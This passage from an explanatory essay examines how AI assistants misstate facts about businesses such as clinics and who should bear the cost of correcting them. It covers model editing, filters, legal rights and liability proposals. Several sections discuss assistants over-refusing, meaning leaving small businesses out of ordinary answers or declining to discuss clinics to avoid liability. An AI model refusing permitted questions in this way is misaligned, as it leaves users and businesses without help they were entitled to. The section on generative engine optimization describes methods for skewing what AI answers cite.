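If the other subject has nothing in common with Hillside, k* · k is 0 and its output stays the same. But if k* is (1, 0) and k is (0.8, 0.6) for a clinic with a similar name, the fraction is 0.8, so 80% of the correction also applies to that clinic, which may well take walk-ins. ROME's full formula reduces this effect for subjects like those in a large sample of text. A small clinic is unlikely to be in the sample, so it gets less protection.

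Later research found weaknesses in model editing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that the layer where a model seems to recall a fact is often not the best one to edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an edit also changed the facts that followed from it. If a clinic moves to another town, for example, its postcode and nearest bus stop change too. Editing methods often failed to make such related changes consistently. Giving the model the new fact along with the question, which is essentially what retrieval does, worked better.

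*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Yang, Sun and colleagues, found that earlier tests had greatly overstated how well model-editing methods work. Success fell from about 97% in earlier reports to 38.5% under more realistic conditions. Many of the earlier tests had fed the model parts of the correct answer while it was responding. The methods also broke down after 1,000 edits in a row. If a model's maker offered corrections to ten million businesses and one in a hundred asked for a single edit, it would have to make 100,000 edits.

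### Retraining and filters

Retraining can correct a fact more thoroughly, but the organization has to wait for the next model, which Seer estimates takes months. The next model may also repeat the mistake if outdated pages still outnumber correct ones.

A filter that blocks any answer containing a certain name or claim is quicker because it leaves the weights alone, but it can easily block too much. In late 2024 ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer," and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter on "Park Dental" would block correct answers about both practices of that name. A filter on the false claim alone would be better, but it could miss the claim if the model worded it differently.

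For most local facts, retrieval is the more promising way to override an error in the weights, but the error stays in the model and may reappear when the assistant answers without searching.

### Who has a legal right to a correction?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. Personal data means information about an identifiable human being. The law does not cover data about companies themselves, including their names and contact details, so a clinic generally can't use it to get wrong opening hours corrected. A doctor who works there could use it if an assistant falsely described her as retired. The distinction is less clear for a sole trader, whose business details may also be personal data.

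Even individuals, who have a legal right to correction, have had trouble using it. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organization, complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block information about the person only by blocking all of it, including what was true. Companies would have the same problem if the law covered them, because a right to a correction doesn't give the chatbot's maker a way to carry it out.

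In 2025 noyb filed a second complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer mixed the false claim with real details, such as his home town. ChatGPT later gained the ability to search the web for information about people and stopped repeating the accusation. This was a practical improvement, whether or not it satisfied the law, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

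### Correction or self-promotion?

An organization can use the same channel to correct an assistant's answers and to make them more flattering. Marketers call the broader practice of changing web content so that AI answers use it more "generative engine optimization". *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested nine techniques on a system that answered each question from five web pages. Adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page raised its visibility by up to 40%. Visibility meant how much of the answer drew on the page, with more weight for text near the top.

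Part of that gain came from other websites losing visibility. When all the pages added citations, the page Google ranked fifth more than doubled its visibility, while the top-ranked page lost about 30%. This shift could help a small clinic whose page ranks below a large directory, whether or not the clinic's page is accurate. The test did not measure whether the answers became more truthful.

Companies already use similar methods. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, drew on a list in which a company ranked itself first, above its competitors, in about 44% of cases. He also found health answers based on a fake study that a company had published. Such tricks don't always work. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, wrote an article naming herself hot-dog champion, but the assistant still named Germain. By then other websites, including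 the BBC's, had mentioned his ranking, if only to explain that it was false.

Seer's correction shows how hard it can be to separate the two motives. Reynolds had a fair complaint, since assistants had turned one old review into a general reputation. But he also wrote, "Was the negative review accurate? Who cares." Perplexity replaced an unreliable criticism with a figure the agency had chosen, a retention rate of 79.2%. That rate means about one in five employees leaves, which some clients might consider high. It also covers all staff, so it doesn't show how often account managers leave.

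OpenAI can confirm that a person represents a clinic, but the clinic could still exaggerate its services. Owners deserve the most trust on simple facts they decide themselves, such as opening hours, and much less on whether they are the best in town. In its guide, Google treats mass-produced pages intended to manipulate AI answers as spam and warns that fake mentions on other sites are less helpful than they seem.

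### What does monitoring cost?

A correction can begin only after somebody notices the error. The cheapest way to look for one is to ask the main assistants about the organization, which Makosiewicz recommends and which costs nothing but time. One question is not enough, because answers vary. If an assistant makes a particular error 20% of the time, the chance of missing it in n tries is 0.8ⁿ:

| Times asked | Chance of missing the error |
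|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Suppose a clinic asks four assistants the same ten questions, five times each, every month. At half a minute per answer, the 200 answers take an employee 100 minutes, which costs about $33 at $20 an hour. Commercial services automate this work. Otterly.AI's cheapest plan cost $29 a month in 2025, and services that track more questions or brands charge hundreds of dollars. The new profiles in ChatGPT provide some figures at no extra effort, but a count of how often ChatGPT mentions a clinic doesn't show whether it gives the correct hours.

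In the earlier example, outside assistants' errors cost a clinic $60 a month, for three hours of staff time. If monitoring and corrections remove half the errors, they save $30, so the clinic roughly breaks even, not counting the time spent fixing pages. A smaller charity with a few mistaken calls a month would lose money. Monitoring makes far more sense for a company like Wolf River Electric, because losing one customer can cost it far more than a year of monitoring.

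## Who should bear the cost?

The cost of a misstatement should usually fall on whoever could have prevented it most easily, which depends on the kind of error. A clinic can correct old hours on its own website in a few minutes, but only an assistant's maker can stop the assistant from inventing a discount. When the error comes from an organization's own chatbot, courts and regulators have mostly put the cost on the organization, so the question is fairly settled. For assistants run by other companies, people have argued for four rules.

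### The maker pays for every false statement

Under this rule, the maker would be strictly liable for harm from a false answer, however careful the maker had been. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament come close to this position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in an October debate they called for AI companies to be held responsible for harm from their models, as other manufacturers are for their products. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

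The best argument for the rule is that the maker controls the system. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno interprets the recent German rulings to mean that a company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says." Economists would add that a maker liable only for carelessness can take reasonable care and then ignore the remaining errors, however many questions its assistant answers. If it had to pay for every error, it would also have to consider whether some questions, such as requests for a company's phone number, are worth answering.

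The best objection to making a chatbot's maker pay for corrections is that the maker is not always at fault. If a clinic forgets to update its website and the chatbot accurately repeats the old hours, the maker would pay for the clinic's mistake, and the clinic would have less reason to update the page.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, objected in the same debate that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the Act doesn't help a misdescribed company much. LG München I noted in its ruling on the two publishers that the Act only lets them complain to a supervisory authority.

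### The maker pays only if it ignores a warning

The American law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?*, tentatively argues that a maker should be liable for a knowing or reckless falsehood if someone has told it about a particular invention and it has refused to act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* explains how this could work:

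1. The person whom the answer describes tells the maker what is false, for example that a quotation doesn't appear in the newspaper the assistant named.
2. An employee of the maker does a basic check, such as searching for the quotation.
3. The maker adds the false claim to a list, and a filter compares new answers with the list before users see them.
4. If the maker doesn't do this fairly promptly, it becomes liable when the assistant repeats the claim.

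Volokh accepts that such a filter would be imperfect and asks only that the chatbot's maker take reasonable steps. He compares the maker to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book it didn't write once it knows about the libel.

He makes an exception for real disputes. If an assistant accurately reports an accusation from a credible source, he is inclined to think the maker shouldn't have to investigate it. The Munich court was stricter, since it made Google prove the complaints its system had taken from customer reviews.

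*AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, proposes a narrower version. The claim must have no source, the user must not have prompted it, and the complaint must identify the exact question and answer. The maker is liable only if it unreasonably fails to act on the complaint and the claim causes actual harm.

It makes sense for a maker to wait for a warning, because it can't know the truth about millions of organizations in advance. But somebody has to notice the error first, and a clinic that hears about it from a patient seldom knows exactly what the patient asked and what the assistant answered. The rule also leaves out everyone the assistant misled before the warning. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes an AI summary that falsely named a newspaper illustrator as an alleged child murderer.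 Google corrected it quickly, but people could already have read it.

Volokh thinks private individuals might also have a claim, even without a warning, if a maker designed its system carelessly.

### The organization looks after its own information

People who sell marketing services tend to favour this rule, at least as practical advice. *Google's recent liability ruling*, a marketing newsletter from Cited, concludes from the Munich ruling that AI answers may misrepresent a business whose information is fragmented.

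This is sensible for simple facts. A clinic knows its new hours before anyone else, one correction can reach several assistants, and accurate answers bring it patients for free.

That lesson doesn't fit the Munich case well, though, because the false accusations came from pages about other companies. Anna Mae's in Ontario also had no errors of its own to correct when Google confused it with a bakery in Illinois. The newsletter itself warns that AI will put together an answer when it lacks the information instead of saying so, which is a good reason to doubt that accurate records are enough.

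### The user is warned and takes the risk

Google argued in Munich that sensible users know they must check AI answers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* gives the most persuasive version of a similar argument. It describes an AI answer as a useful first attempt at research, much like a tip to the police. The law protects people who report honest suspicions because the police will investigate before they act, and a chatbot's maker could deserve similar protection if users also checked its answers before acting on them.

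Volokh rejects the argument because many users will stop at the first answer. He imagines a search that falsely reports malpractice by a doctor. A patient has little reason to check the report because there are plenty of other doctors, but if many patients go elsewhere, they could ruin the practice. Under the earlier rule for checking (p × L > c), the patient's own loss, L, is close to zero, so it is reasonable for the patient not to check.

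A warning also can't settle what the maker owes to someone who never saw it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* explains that users who accept a disclaimer may give up their own right to sue, but not the rights of the people an answer describes.

The rule works better for losses that fall on the user alone, particularly when a check is quick and the stakes are high. It is fair to expect someone to look up a plumber's address before a long drive if the plumber's website shows it clearly.

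### Calabresi's test

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm, without being ordered to.

The party must also be able to see the risk. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the test no longer works for AI, because the most visible person at the scene often looks like the cheapest avoider but has no control over the system. Segal's examples are doctors, drivers and loan officers, and a clinic's receptionist is in a similar position. Segal would instead place liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across the whole system, based on who controls things like training data and monitoring.

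For outside assistants, the maker would nearly always bear the cost, which is right for most errors but not all. OpenAI can't find out through monitoring, for example, that a clinic decided this morning to close early.

| Error | Cheapest way to prevent it | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic's own website shows last year's hours | The clinic updates the page | The clinic |
| The website is right, but the assistant repeats an old directory | The maker gives official pages more weight on hours | The maker |
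| An assistant invents a discount | The maker removes offers that no source supports | The maker |
| An assistant confuses two firms in different towns | The maker compares the addresses in its sources | The maker |
| A question could refer to either of two firms | The assistant asks which one, and the user answers | The maker if the assistant doesn't ask, the user if the user answers wrongly |

The case for having a chatbot's maker bear the cost of correction is strongest when the chatbot invents a discount. To find such an error, a gym would have to question every major chatbot repeatedly, and every other gym would have to do the same. The maker can run one check on all its chatbot's answers. The Munich court made a similar point about AI Overviews.

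Responsibility is harder to assign in real cases. If Google's AI took the $4 pizza from an old page on Stefanina's own website, the restaurant could have prevented part of the problem by removing the page. Only Google could find out which page its system had used, so it would be reasonable to treat the error as Google's unless Google can show the source.

### Many small losses

In the earlier clinic example, the figure was three staff hours lost a month. If 1,000 organizations each lose that much time to one type of error, such as invented walk-in hours, the total is 3,000 hours a month, or $60,000 at $20 an hour. The fix is worth making if the chatbot's maker can remove the error for less than $60,000 a month.

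American courts know this reasoning from Judge Learned Hand. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* gives Hand's test for negligence, under which people are careless if they omit a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm and L is the size of the loss. Here P × L is $60,000 a month. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the maker could spend up to 600 engineering hours a month, the work of nearly four full-time engineers. If the fix removed only half the errors, the limit would be 300 hours.

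Yet each organization loses only $60 a month, so none has much reason to sue. A rule that depends on warnings would not solve this either. If 5% of the organizations notice the error and the maker corrects only what they report, the corrections save only 150 of the 3,000 hours. The rule would work far better if it required the maker to look for a common cause after a few similar complaints.

John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, suggests that there may be too little liability rather than too much. Someone who learns of a false answer but doesn't know who read it will struggle to prove that it caused any loss. Goldberg also expects disclaimers to make some judges more sceptical about that proof, even where they don't defeat the claim. A clinic suing over a chatbot's false answer would face both problems.

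### Would assistants stop naming small businesses?

Critics of the Munich ruling worry that chatbot makers will respond by leaving businesses out of answers. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will stop naming ambiguous businesses. The German law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), warns of incentives for overly restrictive moderation.

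The objection makes economic sense because a maker that pays for all the harm from its answers still receives only part of the benefit. In the clinic example, 100 wrong answers cost $60 in staff time, or 60 cents each. At a 5% error rate, that is 3 cents per answer, averaged over all answers. Suppose an answer earns the maker 1 cent and is worth 20 cents to the patient. The maker, patient and clinic together gain 18 cents, but the maker loses 2 cents if it pays for the harm, so it would rather not answer. To break even, it would have to reduce the error rate to about 1.7%.

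The maker might not fix an error even when the fix is worthwhile for society as a whole. The 1,000 clinics account for two million answers a month, which earn the maker $20,000. A fix that costs $40,000 and saves $60,000 is well worth making, but the maker would lose $20,000 a month by making it. The maker could avoid that loss by dropping the answers.

There is very little evidence of what makers do. Aesthetify, the German clinic company, switched off its own chatbot after a legal warning, which suggests that some organizations do withdraw their chatbots. Google instead kept naming the Munich publishers' shop after their complaint and added that readers should not confuse it with the dubious company. That was the best result for the shop, but it is only one case, and Google changed the text before the court ruled.

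No study appears to have measured whether assistants have named fewer small firms since the ruling. A researcher could test this by tracking the same kinds of local searches in Germany and Austria, which share a language but have separate courts. This comparison would not reveal the effect if Google changed its German-language answers everywhere.

Volokh warns in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that liability may lead chatbot makers to limit answers that name real people, and that new companies may be unable to afford insurance that OpenAI can easily buy. But other industries have made the same complaint, and the law has generally allowed claims against them anyway, partly to push them towards safer designs.

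An assistant's maker also has options between answering in full and leaving a clinic out. For example, the assistant could name the clinic and link to its website instead of giving an uncertain closing time.

### Product liability

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the remedy with the widest reach in Europe, will do almost nothing about ordinary misstatements. It makes manufacturers liable without fault and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having already adopted national laws implementing it.

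Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a company can't. The directive also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any injury, property damage or loss of data, so it wouldn't cover the receptionist's hours or a patient's taxi fare. A patient whose condition got worse after an assistant sent her to a closed clinic might have a claim, but under the directive, information is not a product. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information or the working of the software.

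The Socialists and Greens want to bring back the separate AI liability rules that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would also treat AI systems as products. It goes further by defining harm to include "financial or reputational injury," so a claimant would not have to show damage to reputation. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* lists individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General as able to sue. A clinic that operates as a company might therefore have to persuade its state attorney general to sue. The bill is still in committee, according to Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act*.

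### Correction, insurance and collective claims

Two related New York bills would stop chatbot operators from disclaiming liability when false information from a chatbot causes a user financial loss. Under *Assembly Bill A222A* (New York State Senate), an operator would avoid liability if it corrected the information and largely repaired the harm within 30 days of notice. The bills mainly target organizations' own chatbots. Their wording might also cover OpenAI as the operator of ChatGPT, but only for users' losses, so a clinic that ChatGPT misdescribed would get no compensation. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* lists the Senate bill as in committee in January 2026.

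None of these measures gives an organization the right to require the maker of an outside assistant to correct misstated opening hours. OpenAI's business profiles give organizations a way to correct errors, but OpenAI provides this voluntarily.

Insurance would help makers more than the organizations their chatbots misdescribe, because a clinic losing $60 a month has little use for it. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to check that their insurance policies match the wider European rules, because businesses can't exclude liability to injured people by contract. If insurers charged more to makers with higher error rates, premiums could also encourage accuracy.

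Collective action suits small losses better. Together, the 1,000 clinics lose $720,000 a year, which might be enough for a lawyer to take the case, but they would have to show that the same fault affected them all. The EU's system of representative actions protects consumers, so it would help patients rather than clinics.

An ombudsman, an independent official who settles complaints without a court, could make individual claims worthwhile. According to UTS, two staff members of Australia's Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman have argued for an ombudsman to handle complaints about online services. If a complaint is free to file, takes a $20-an-hour employee half an hour and has an 80% chance of success, it is worth making for any loss above $12.50, compared with about $281 for the court claim in the earlier example.

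| Remedy | Status | Would it cover an outside assistant's wrong closing time? |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Applies from December 2026 | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in committee | Possibly, as a financial injury |
| New York chatbot bills | In committee in January 2026 | Possibly for the user, but not for the clinic |
| OpenAI's business profiles | Voluntary, in beta | Yes, but without compensation |
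| Ombudsman for online services | Proposal in Australia | Yes, if its powers covered businesses as well as consumers |

A regulator with the right powers could cover the same errors without waiting for complaints. It could ask the main assistants about a few hundred clinics, have the clinics check the answers, and estimate the total cost of the errors. If a fix would cost less, the regulator could order the maker to carry it out or pay a fine. It would also need to count any correct answers lost to the fix, since otherwise the maker could comply by having its assistant refuse to discuss clinics.
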